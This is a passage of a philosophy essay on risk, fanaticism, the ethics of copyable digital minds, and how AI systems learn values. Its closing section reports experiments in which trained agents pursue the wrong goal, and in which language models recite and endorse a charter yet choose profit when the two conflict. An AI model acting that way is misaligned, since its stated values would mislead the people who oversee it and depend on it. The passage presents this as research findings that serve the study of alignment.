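Even a timid theory can recommend long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was also wonderful in the past, but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give the same benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are fake. A theory that caps total value may favour the second policy, because if the records are true, the world is already near the cap and the first policy adds almost nothing.

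### Recklessness and infinite value

The simplest objection to recklessness is that it implies that the dying woman should give up her year. It also conflicts with a dominance principle, on which one gamble is better than a second if it is better than every possible outcome of the second.

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is worth 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes, but it cannot be better than itself. Given two separate gambles of this kind, one would give up any prize from the second to play the first, yet neither gamble is better than the other. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads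 to similar gambles, whether or not it uses expected values. To avoid contradiction, such a theory must reject either the principle that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other, or the even more obvious principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Infinite payoffs cause more serious trouble. For any finite good x and any chance p, however small, recklessness implies that some finite payoff y with chance p is better than x for certain. An infinite payoff with the same chance is at least as good as that, so by transitivity it is also better than x. Any chance of an infinite payoff, such as eternal happiness, is therefore better than any finite good, however certain. The odds no longer matter in that comparison, though they still matter when someone chooses between finite long shots.

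The reckless also can't easily avoid the problem by giving infinite payoffs a probability of zero. As Beckstead points out, they would then have to be willing to bet their life savings against a penny that such payoffs are impossible, and few people are sure enough about physics and religion to do that.

Suppose our descendants reach the limits of technology and become almost certain that nobody can achieve infinite value. They can spend their resources on building a finite utopia or on more research into infinite value. Under a reckless theory, they should probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure would make success less likely, but they would have to continue until they were absolutely certain that success was impossible, which might never happen. This seems the worst consequence of recklessness, because no finite good could be a reason to stop.

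The consequences for present choices may be milder. If infinite value is possible, later generations will be better placed to achieve it, so the best way to pursue it may be to help humanity survive and flourish, which is a sensible aim anyway. But our reasons would still change. The main reason to avoid smoking would be to live long enough for someone to discover a source of infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

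Rejecting reckless theories may not be enough to avoid this result, because a person who merely suspects that one of them is true can end up reckless as well. Let u₁, u₂, … uₙ be the scores that the theories a person takes seriously give to outcomes, and suppose that each theory ranks gambles by their expected scores. Suppose that the person's own preferences also follow expected scores, u, and that they prefer any option that some theory ranks higher and none ranks lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that

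u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every α is positive. If the scores of one theory have no upper limit, then neither does u, except in the unlikely event that theories cancel each other exactly. Beckstead and Thomas think that this may count against treating moral uncertainty in this way. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most probable and disregard the others.

### Wilkinson's defence

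Wilkinson accepts the gamble on positronium. He calls his view fanaticism, a name Beckstead used only for the claim about infinite payoffs. Wilkinson's version is nearly the same as recklessness. It says that for any finite value v and any positive probability, there is some finite value V such that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. He supports it with principles weaker than expected value theory, and argues that people who reject it face four problems. They must refuse attractive trades like the devil's. They must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their rankings. Their rankings must depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. And they must often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

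The Capped Model from the earlier table of long histories, with its limit of 10¹², illustrates the problem of inconsistent rankings. Under this model, a 90 per cent chance of saving ten lives is better than saving five for certain, but the order reverses if both numbers are a trillion times larger. Saving five trillion lives for certain achieves more than 99 per cent of the maximum value, while a 90 per cent chance of saving ten trillion can't be worth more than 90 per cent of it.

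Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that attitudes to risk may reasonably depend on the stakes. This fits ordinary behaviour, since someone may bet £5 on a horse but refuse to bet their house at the same odds. A fanatic can answer that losing a house ruins a person's life and losing £5 does not, whereas each life saved matters just as much to the person who lives it, however many others are saved. That answer would persuade only someone who already doubts that the value of additional lives declines.

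Wilkinson also argues that people's horror at fanaticism is weak evidence against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a small chance as no chance will think the devil's last ticket is worthless, however large the prize.

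The same habit could also weaken the case against timidity. If people hardly notice a drop of 0.1 per cent, they may approve of each trade mainly because they overlook the loss. The psychological evidence is therefore a reason to trust our reactions less, both to the single trades and to the last ticket, but it does not clearly favour either side.

### Mixed rules and exceptions

Giving up transitivity would preserve all the judgements about pairs of tickets. Each ticket could be better than the one before, and the first still better than the last. But for every ticket there would be a better one, so the woman could not use the theory to decide which to keep. She might even pay the devil to swap the last ticket for the first, which would leave her where she started but poorer, and then begin trading again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they say it would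 be fair to become more confident in this option, since their arguments raise new problems only for the other two.

In the dissertation, Beckstead takes this option as practical advice, at least for now. He would compare finite outcomes by expected value, with no ceiling, and assume that whatever is best for the far future is also the best way to pursue infinite value. If that assumption fails and people have to weigh infinite value against finite value, he recommends switching to a timid rule.

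He admits that the resulting ranking is non-transitive, as three options show. The rule for finite outcomes ranks a tiny chance of some vast payoff above a certain good, and the same chance of an infinite payoff is better still. But the timid rule can rank the certain good above that infinite gamble, which makes the ranking circular. The advice is also reckless if followed to the letter, because the devil's tickets are all finite and the woman would therefore accept every trade. She could presumably stop if she followed the aim behind the advice, which is to use each rule where its results are plausible.

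Beckstead claims only that nobody has a better theory than this mixture of rules, not that the mixture is true. He compares moral theories to software, which often fails when it receives extreme inputs or when programmers fix a fault they don't understand. Physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade although they knew it was inconsistent, and they still use quantum mechanics and general relativity where each works. But physicists can find out by experiment where each theory works. In ethics, we would have to rely on our intuitions about extreme cases to decide where a rule gives plausible results, and those intuitions conflict, so the mixture is reasonable only as a stopgap.

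Another approach is to write exceptions into the theory itself. Its supporters regard simplicity as only one virtue of a theory, so they think enough strong intuitions can justify a more complicated one. A rule might require people to maximise expected value except in cases like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If the victim's belief in the promise shrinks more slowly than the promised reward grows, then for a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

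An exception can make a theory match more intuitions, but it can't make the three principles consistent, and its wording determines which of the three problems the theory has. If the rule ignores all chances below one in 10,000, it is timid, and the dying woman must refuse the 9,206th trade after accepting 9,205 that looked just as good. If it approves every individual trade and forbids only swapping the first ticket directly for the last, it is non-transitive. If a large enough payoff can override the exception, the rule is still reckless.

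Ignoring small probabilities may also change less than its supporters hope. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that doing so protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not defeat the case for prioritizing the far future. A one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, as in Bostrom's example, would be well above any likely threshold for ignoring probabilities, though the difference one donor makes might not be.

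Ordinary judgements give some guidance about how small a chance must be before it can be ignored. A threshold of one in 10,000 is too high, because people who followed it would not bother with a seat belt on a short drive. But ordinary judgements don't help to choose among thresholds below the smallest risks that people care about in everyday life. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion and someone who ignores chances below one in 10²⁰ could agree about every ordinary risk, but the first would stop trading with the devil after about 20,700 tickets and the second after about 46,000.

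## Digital minds and copying: when the concepts in a principle stop applying

Each rule about risk gave a definite answer about the devil's tickets, though often one that was hard to accept. In other unfamiliar cases, a principle gives no definite answer. For example, the rule about keeping promises didn't settle who owes the £100 after the borrower's fission, because the features that usually identify a single person, such as one body and one continuous set of memories, no longer identify exactly one. This is a case of concept splintering, in which features that had always occurred together under one concept separate in new conditions. Concept splintering also affects AI systems that learn concepts from examples.

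Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) warn in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that AI might destabilize much of ethics in this way. They mainly argue that some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any morally relevant respect, and would therefore deserve similar moral consideration. They think only psychological and social properties matter directly, so it makes no difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. But an AI could match us in reasoning, joy and suffering and still live in ways no human can, for example by copying itself.

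Schwitzgebel and Garza compare moral intuition to intuitive physics, much as Broome compared it to judging a log by eye. Broome wanted philosophers to rely on theory where intuition fails, but Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that ethicists will ever have theories sound enough for this, because ethicists develop and judge their theories partly by intuition.

In a 2015 blog post, *how robots and monsters might break*, Schwitzgebel wrote that moral systems of every kind assume the moral community consists of stable, distinct individuals with roughly equal abilities to think and feel, and make special provisions for animals, infants and people with severe mental disabilities. He thought this assumption was at risk. *Strange Intelligence* (2026), his draft paper that assumes AI could be conscious, develops the idea by focusing on two kinds of "monster", which pose problems for different families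 of theories.

### Utility monsters and fission-fusion monsters

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. In Schwitzgebel and Garza's version, the monster gets a hundred units of pleasure from each cookie, while a human gets one. Suppose the monster and 99 people have 100 cookies. Sharing them equally produces 199 units of pleasure, and giving them all to the monster produces 10,000. If we must maximise total pleasure, we must therefore give the monster every cookie.

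In ordinary life, sharing widely tends to produce the most pleasure. People have similar capacities for pleasure, and each extra cookie usually adds less than the one before, so a utilitarian has good reason to give the next one to someone who has had none. Sharing no longer produces the most pleasure when the monster is involved, because it enjoys every cookie far more than anyone else would and never gets full. Utilitarianism still gives a definite answer in this case, as the average view did for the two hells.

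Parfit doubted that Nozick's example of the utility monster had much force, because we cannot imagine, even dimly, a life millions of times better than the best human life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that some digital minds could make the monster real. They also cite Parfit's point that large populations give similar results without requiring us to imagine such a life. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could run 10,000 digital minds, each exactly as happy as that person. Adding up welfare would then favour the digital minds, although none has an unimaginably good life. Theories of rights protect humans less in this case, since each of the 10,000 has an ordinary claim to live.

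Rights help against a single utility monster, because one might say that no amount of pleasure for the monster can justify taking everything from somebody else. But if people have rights because they can reason, an AI that reasons much better than we do might deserve more rights than we have. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider treating rationality as a threshold that humans have already passed. Everyone above it would have equal status, with an equal share of goods and one vote each.

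This rule requires us to count individuals, but a fission-fusion monster can divide and merge at will. On 31 October it is one being. On 1 November it divides into a million beings, each with the original's memories and values, and each collects a cookie from the welfare office. On 2 November they all vote for the same candidate. On 3 November they merge into one being that has a million cookies and remembers casting a million votes.

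A human voter has one body, makes one decision and lives with the result as one person. On 2 November a million beings make decisions, but if they then merge, only one will live with the result. If we count them as one, we deny food and votes to a million beings who can each think and suffer, and who may decide not to merge. But counting them as a million would let anyone who can divide outvote everyone who can't. Waiting to see whether they merge would leave them without food or votes in the meantime.

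Total utilitarians seem to avoid this problem, because they can add up pleasures without counting the individuals who have them. Average utilitarians need that count because they divide total well-being by it. Suppose a million people have an average well-being of 50, and one AI at 80 divides into a million copies, all at 80. The average rises from about 50 to 65, then falls back to about 50 when the copies merge.

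### Duplicates, votes and population

Copying can cause trouble even without merging. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the paper, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI called Robo-Elon who creates a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. Each duplicate is a conscious adult with the same abilities as the original, so each seems to deserve the same rights. Suppose one candidate was going to win by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million. If the duplicates all vote for the other candidate, that candidate wins by 5.8 million to 5.2 million.

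People develop adult judgement only through a long and expensive upbringing, and they often end up disagreeing with their parents, so nobody can win an election by having children. Robo-Elon's duplicates have adult judgement from the start, but they have had no upbringing of their own and no time to form independent opinions.

We could make a million duplicates of a digital mind wait for the vote. Schwitzgebel thinks that eighteen years would be excessive for minds that are already mature. A seven-year wait, typical for immigrants who apply for citizenship, could still cause political chaos after a few election cycles. Meanwhile, a million competent adults would have to obey laws they had no say in. We could instead divide one vote among all the duplicates. This would be fair on the first day, but in twenty years they may have different jobs, families and opinions, and each would still have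 only a millionth of a vote. If we increased their votes as they diverged, officials would have to inspect people's minds and decide whose opinions were independent, which no democracy does to human twins.

Similar problems would arise over the census, unemployment benefits, health subsidies and places at community colleges. Governments could limit fission to once a year, but if every AI divided each year, the population would still grow by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. Ten thousand AI persons would become about ten million in a decade and ten billion in two, more than the number of humans now alive. If new AIs had to wait seven years to vote, the number of AI voters would still double every year, seven years behind the population.

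We can let people have as many children as they like partly because pregnancy is a burden, babies need years of expensive care, and children can't have babies of their own for at least fifteen years. AI persons who reproduced by fission would face none of these limits. The state could impose similar burdens and delays on them, or designers could give them humanlike reproductive lives, but Schwitzgebel admits that these restrictions might seem needless to the AIs. They would also limit a freedom that most people consider basic.

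Dividing property might slow fission without a ban. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps half of the original's money should go to the duplicate. If someone with £1,024,000 divides every year, and all the duplicates do the same, each will have £1,000 after ten years. Anyone who cared about their successors would probably stop well before then. But if some carried on, there would be many poor people with the same claim to public help as anyone else.

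### When a copy dies

Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) describes Shriya, an AI who stores a copy of her mind once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier. She remembers nothing after the backup and has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel asks whether we should mourn. If her last backup had been ten years old, or made when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death.

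When a human being dies, the body stops working, the stream of experience ends, memories and character disappear, relationships end, and the person has no future. Shriya's accident destroys a body and five months of memories but leaves most of the rest. Destroying one of two duplicates can also cause some of these losses without the others. A day after the duplication, the other duplicate still has almost everything that would be lost, but after twenty years the destruction may be nearly as bad as an ordinary death. In what Schwitzgebel calls the Death Dilemma, we can either treat death as all or nothing, in which case it loses much of its moral importance, or keep its importance and accept that death comes in degrees.

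Parfit had faced a similar choice in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He could not be both, since they were two different people, and there was no reason he should be one and not the other. Yet he would have survived if just one transplant had succeeded, and he asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is psychological continuity and the direct connections of memory, intention and character, and these connections come in degrees.

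On Parfit's view, the person who is divided in two had no reason to fear the operation as he would fear death. But that doesn't settle who owns his house or owes his debts afterward. Each of the two resulting people is as closely connected to him as an ordinary survivor would be, so the connections alone don't determine whether each owes half of his debts or all of them.

If death comes in degrees, a death might be worse the more the dead person differs from the surviving backup or duplicate. Schwitzgebel tests this idea by imagining two duplicates who separated twenty years ago but have lived almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. On this view, destroying one now would be hardly worse than destroying a day-old duplicate. But each has twenty years of relationships, and someone married to one of them presumably loves that person and not whoever happens to be similar. Among human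 beings, difference, time lived and relationships build up together, so our judgements about ordinary deaths are little help in deciding how much each matters.

Treating death as a matter of degree also makes other rules harder to apply. Suppose Shriya promised in July to give some lectures in China, and the Shriya restored from the March backup dreads giving them. Schwitzgebel suggests that perhaps she should keep the promise if she has lost five months, but that losing five years might release her. She has a stronger argument against being held responsible for a crime committed in July. If someone had installed the March backup in a second body immediately, nobody would hold that second Shriya responsible for what the first one did in July. The actual case differs only in that the installation came later.

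Parfit would have had some sympathy with Shriya's argument, since he thought a convict with only weak psychological connections to the person who committed the crime may deserve less punishment. But a court that accepted it would encourage criminals to make a backup, commit the crime and then destroy themselves. If the court rejected the argument, it would have to explain why a delay makes someone guilty.

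Deciding whom to rescue is harder still when some of the people have backups. In one example, firefighters can save either a human couple or Shriya and Alaleh, two AI persons with backups from seven months ago. Schwitzgebel thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans. But if people who cannot be replaced always come first, in health care as well as in fires, AI persons don't have fully equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that the comparison can favour the AI. If an eighty-year-old woman has ten more years to live and her artificial twin has a thousand, the twin's destruction is arguably the greater tragedy.

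Copies of an AI might not need to mind dying. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss Christopher Grau's suggestion that designers might give AIs a less vivid sense of where one self ends and another begins. We might then do better to apply an ethics that readily sacrifices one of these AIs to benefit another. Designing AIs this way would make duplicates easier to fit into moral theory, but Schwitzgebel asks whether a being who is too casual about its own death fails to appreciate its own worth. The design would also be convenient for anyone who wanted to dispose of the copies, which is a reason to be suspicious of the suggestion.

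### Minds that run fast or slow

Schwitzgebel also imagines an AI person who saves money by running duplicates or children slowly. The number of thoughts, joys and pains a mind has in a year is roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind that runs at a tenth of human speed has about a tenth as many as a human does.

| | Ten times human speed | One tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in 18 calendar years | 180 years | 1.8 years |
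| Experience between elections four years apart | 40 years | About 5 months |
| Experience in a ten-year prison sentence | 100 years | 1 year |
| Calendar time for ten years of experience | 1 year | 100 years |

Many rules use calendar time to measure how much of someone's life has passed, which works when everyone lives at about the same speed. But suppose one digital mind runs ten times faster than a human and another runs ten times slower. Prison sentences of equal calendar length would be far harsher for the fast mind. Judges could adjust sentences so that both minds experienced ten years in prison, but the slow one would then be locked up for a century, and everyone outside who lived at human speed might be dead by the end. The fast one would be free after a year, which might do little to protect the public.

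Giving votes in proportion to experienced time would be worse. A slow mind would get a tenth of a vote, and a rich AI could buy more influence by buying faster processors. It seems better to give each mind one vote and use experienced time only where the rule is about experience, such as when deciding how harsh a punishment is. That requires knowing the purpose of each rule, and some rules have several. Prison, for example, is meant both to punish offenders and to keep them away from other people. Schwitzgebel asks what would happen if minds could change speed at will or pause. A prisoner who could pause for ten calendar years would serve a ten-year sentence without experiencing any of it.

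### Counting minds that overlap

In the cases so far, it was clear how many minds existed at any moment. If systems like today's large language models were conscious, even the number of minds would be uncertain. Schwitzgebel, who cites Shiller (2025) and several others on this question, explains that much of the difficulty arises because these systems spread their processing over many processors, each of which handles many conversations at once. Suppose a company runs one model on 1,000 processors, which together handle 50,000 conversations. We might count one mind, 1,000 or 50,000, depending on whether we count models, processors or conversations. We would have to choose among these counts before we could apply a rule that gives each mind one vote.

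Register (2025) discusses puzzles closer to Shriya's and also finds that they multiply. Dung and Register (2026) suggest that we might resolve some of them by considering a belief-like attitude of self-concern. Whether a future being is you might then depend partly on whether you are concerned about it as yourself.

Schwitzgebel has three objections to using self-concern to identify individuals. It might identify too few, since an extremely self-sacrificing AI could have very little concern for itself and still deserve moral consideration. It might also identify too many, since a deluded person could feel self-concern for a coffee mug. And self-concern comes in degrees, so it wouldn't restore a sharp line between one person and another. The first objection is the most serious in practice, because a company could avoid obligations to its AIs by designing them not to care about themselves.

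Minds can also be partly joined. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on joint work with Luke Roelofs, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes networked minds from combined ones. Networked minds can pass mental states to each other directly, for example by placing an experience in each other's memory. The Hogan twins, whose brains are connected, may be a human example, since they report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts. Combined minds share some of the very same mental states, because they overlap or because one is part of another. Sebo sees a mild form of this when two people take a walk together and their individual intentions make up a shared one.

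If two minds share a single pleasure, we have to decide whether it counts once or twice. Sebo thinks it should probably count once, although each mind may get further pleasure from noticing how good it feels. Counting it twice would let someone add a million units of welfare by connecting a million minds to one pleasant experience. But if shared pleasures count only once, and two minds shared all their pleasures, destroying one of them would not reduce total welfare. So once minds can overlap, total utilitarians need to count individuals or explain why they needn't.

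Sebo rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that two selves no longer have duties to each other once they are closely enough connected. If someone's daytime self wants to stay sober tonight and their night-time self will want to drink, he thinks the daytime self should look for a compromise and use force only as a last resort. If the night-time self then cheats on their partner, the daytime self is not to blame but may still have to apologise, just as a president may have to apologise for what a predecessor did.

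Separating blame from accountability in this way could help us decide how to treat the restored Shriya. She might owe compensation to the victims of the July crime without deserving prison for it. Some victims would find that inadequate, but requiring compensation would remove much of the benefit of committing a crime and starting again from a backup.

Sebo goes further and claims that individual persons were never the only beings that mattered in ethics. He compares them to nation states. Scholars of international relations used to explain events mainly by what states did. When globalisation made companies, local groups and international bodies more prominent, scholars realised that these had been important all along. Sebo thinks the parts of a person and the groups people belong to may likewise always have had their own interests, duties and virtues. On his view, connected minds would show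 that the concept of a person was only ever a useful approximation.

### Hard cases that ethics already has

One could reply that ethics has always dealt with uncertain identity and status. People with amnesia still owe what they borrowed. Families and doctors make decisions for patients with dementia or in comas. Courts declare missing people dead, then have to sort out their property and marriages if they come back. On this view, Shriya's missing five months are like amnesia, and we could treat her the way we treat people with amnesia.

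A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2015 post sharpened this objection by arguing that moral systems can't really depend on the assumption that everyone is a stable individual with roughly equal abilities, because they already make special provisions for animals, infants and people with severe mental disabilities. This reader thought that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not whether it is an individual, a fragment or a whole. Another reader described, but did not accept, a Kantian version in which every possible agent is open to reasons, so one moral framework covers them all, however strange their bodies or boundaries. He thought that our ways of understanding other agents are a set of tricks that have worked so far, and that nobody knows how much further they will work.

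The appeal to suffering is enough to rule out torturing a duplicate, but not to settle how many votes a million duplicates should have. Among human precedents, amnesia is a fairly good guide to Shriya's promises, but twins are a poor guide to Robo-Elon's duplicates, because people can't produce a million adult twins before an election. The human cases are also rare, and hardly anyone brings them about for gain, so we can treat them as exceptions to a rule without weakening it. This no longer works when anyone with enough money can create a million exceptions overnight.

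Schwitzgebel doesn't regard the problem as a catastrophe, and he and Garza offer a partial solution. On one view of colour, an object is brown if ordinary people would see it as brown in normal conditions. Perhaps an action is likewise right if ordinary people would judge it right after thinking about it carefully enough. If so, careful human judgement can't be hopelessly wrong about fission-fusion monsters, because it helps to determine the right answer. One society might give the monsters many rights and another might give them few, and both might end up with a coherent morality.

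That would make our errors smaller, but it would also conveniently let human beings set the standard for beings who might judge differently. Schwitzgebel and Garza limit this freedom by insisting that some moral facts are fixed. They say it would be a disaster to create large numbers of AIs as self-aware and as capable of suffering as we are, only to torture, enslave and kill them for trivial reasons. We can be confident of this without deciding exactly how many AIs there are or when one becomes another.

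### Whether humanity keeps its priority

Sometimes a principle does give a definite verdict about strange minds, and the verdict favours them over humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025), a review of three books on the moral status of animals and AI, describes two arguments of this kind. One starts from the principle that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. It adds the hypothesis that each insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for at least as much as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. Even if the hypothesis is only 10 per cent likely, the insects would still outweigh us by about a hundred to one.

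The other argument is about AI. Suppose that beings who can consciously deliberate at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and that AI systems will soon be able to deliberate this well. If these systems are numerous and their interests conflict with ours, ours will often have to give way.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that many philosophers accept principles like these and that the scientific claims are not unreasonable. We must therefore either accept that humanity deserves much lower priority than it now gets or reject something that led to that conclusion. They took no stand in the 2025 draft, but in the version that *Ethics* published in 2026, they said they were divided. One is tempted to accept the conclusion, and the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies it.

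The first reason to accept it is that we are biased. The judgement that humans come first fails Rawls's test for considered judgements, because every human being has something to gain from it. We all share this bias, so our agreement adds little evidence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also doubt the obvious defence of our priority, which is that humans rank above insects because human minds are more sophisticated. By that reasoning, an AI with a still more sophisticated mind would rank above humans. We could avoid this by saying that humans have just passed the highest threshold that matters, but both philosophers find that claim suspiciously self-serving.

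Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* treats it as a serious possibility that every being that matters morally has an equal stake in life. If that is true, and a runaway trolley is heading for either a human stranger or two ants, we should save the ants. Hardly anyone would. Those who reject the conclusion can hold to that judgment even when it conflicts with a general principle about moral status, because one can be surer of the judgment than of any such principle. Sebo himself softens the conclusion by appealing to special relationships and to our greater ability to help those nearby. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that you may have no relationship with the stranger, while the ants may live in your garden.

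Another reason to doubt the insect argument doesn't depend on our preference for ourselves. The argument extends a linear rule, proportional concern, from people to beings with far less capacity. An alternative rule makes concern proportional to the square of a being's capacity. Among people whose capacities range from 0.9 to 1.1 times the average, the squares range from 0.81 to 1.21, and nobody's judgements about how much concern people deserve are precise enough to tell the two rules apart. But if an insect has a millionth of a human being's capacity, the squared rule gives it a weight of 10⁻¹². All the insects together would then count for only ten million people, and humanity would outweigh them by about 800 to one.

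The squared rule has its own problem: it implies that the same amount of pain matters less in a being that can feel little than in one that can feel a lot. The proportional rule follows more naturally from the idea that equal pains matter equally, so its supporters can claim a higher prior for it. But the weight it gives insects depends heavily on a guess about how much they can feel, and changing that guess from a millionth to a billionth would reduce their total weight to about that of humanity.

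The AI argument doesn't involve such a long extrapolation, since the AIs would be at least as capable as the humans we already give equal rights. Changing how concern varies at very low capacities would therefore not affect it. But the argument does depend on how many AIs there are. If only a few thousand existed, equal rights would leave most human interests secure, but if ten thousand AIs and all their copies each divided in two every year, they would outnumber us within twenty years, unless we decided to count each line of duplicates as a single person.

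## AI systems that learn values from examples

Like philosophers, developers of AI systems fit values to familiar cases and then rely on them elsewhere. They can't list the right action for every situation a system will meet, so they train it on examples of good judgement and count on it to show the same judgement in new situations. The examples a system learned from are its training distribution, and a case unlike them is out-of-distribution for that system. It is easier to study how values extend to unfamiliar cases in AI systems than in people, because an experimenter can train the same system twice on different examples and test both versions on thousands of invented cases.

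### From human judgements to a system's values

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually acquires its values in several stages. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, which includes much of what people have said about right and wrong. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

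In a common version, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that scores two points more than its rival should therefore win about 88 per cent of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. But the match depends only on answers that somebody compared. If one could add a million points to the score of an answer unlike any of them, the reward model would fit the human judgements just as well. In practice training can't change one score in isolation, so the known scores constrain the unknown ones, in ways that depend on the network's design and earlier training as well as on people's choices.

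Developers can also use written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), a long document about the values it wants them to have. A principle such as "do not deceive people" covers more cases than any list of examples. But Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that a model trained in this way learns which revisions count as following the principles, not what the principles mean. Principles also conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do when someone asks a dangerous question, and the model has to weigh them in a way it learned during training. Ross's list of duties likewise gives no rule for weighing duties that conflict.

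### The coin at the end of the level

An AI system can behave correctly throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example, a 2022 experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

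"Get the coin" and "go right" produced the same moves in every training level, so success in training gave no reason to favour either rule, just as experience with ordinary debts doesn't tell us what is owed by a borrower who divides into two people. Which rule the system learned depended on something like a prior, its tendency to pick up certain patterns, often the simplest, before others. A system trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green. One medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

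Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried something similar with much larger language models. They invented a job in which a model reads about five ships and a trade route, then picks a ship. Before teaching the job, they trained one copy of a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit favoured different ships, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit model chose the profitable ship 92 per cent of the time.

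The documents therefore worked as a weak prior. Baines and colleagues repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The other 8,028 examples were ambiguous between the two motives, so only the changed examples indicated which was right, and they all favoured the same one. This means that a small number of careless examples can determine what a system does whenever its possible motives would lead to different actions.

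Talking to the models would not have revealed the change, because the altered charter model recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the original did. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the profitable ship.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that a model had read about but never practised. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's rules and tested them on the other two. One model obeyed these two rules 19 per cent of the time without the documents and 53 per cent with the documents. Another obeyed them 26 per cent of the time without the documents and 37 per cent with them. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. The rules were about ships, chosen because the models could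 have no earlier associations with them, and companies may have better ways to train their models. Still, the new cases were very close to the old ones, with the same job, the same charter and the same number of ships.

### When a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong coined the term model splintering for what the section on digital minds called concept splintering. *Concept Extrapolation*, which he wrote with Franklin and others, illustrates it with death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A police AI that learned this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The paper proposes concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think that only mathematically defined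 concepts never splinter. That wouldn't help a utilitarian much, because utilitarians add up well-being, which has no exact definition.

Concept extrapolation can proceed in three steps: notice that a concept has split, meaning that criteria which used to agree now give different answers, list the ways the concept might extend, and then ask someone or act cautiously. Suppose a hospital system learns to recognise death from old records. One could train three versions, one relying on the heart, one on the brain, and one on whether any treatment could revive the person. All three match every record, so a disagreement about a new patient would show that the concept has split.

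| Patient | Heart has stopped | Brain has stopped working | No treatment can bring the person back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death in the old records | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Transplant patient on a heart-lung machine | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Patient on a ventilator with no brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Future patient whose brain doctors can rebuild | Dead | Dead | Alive |

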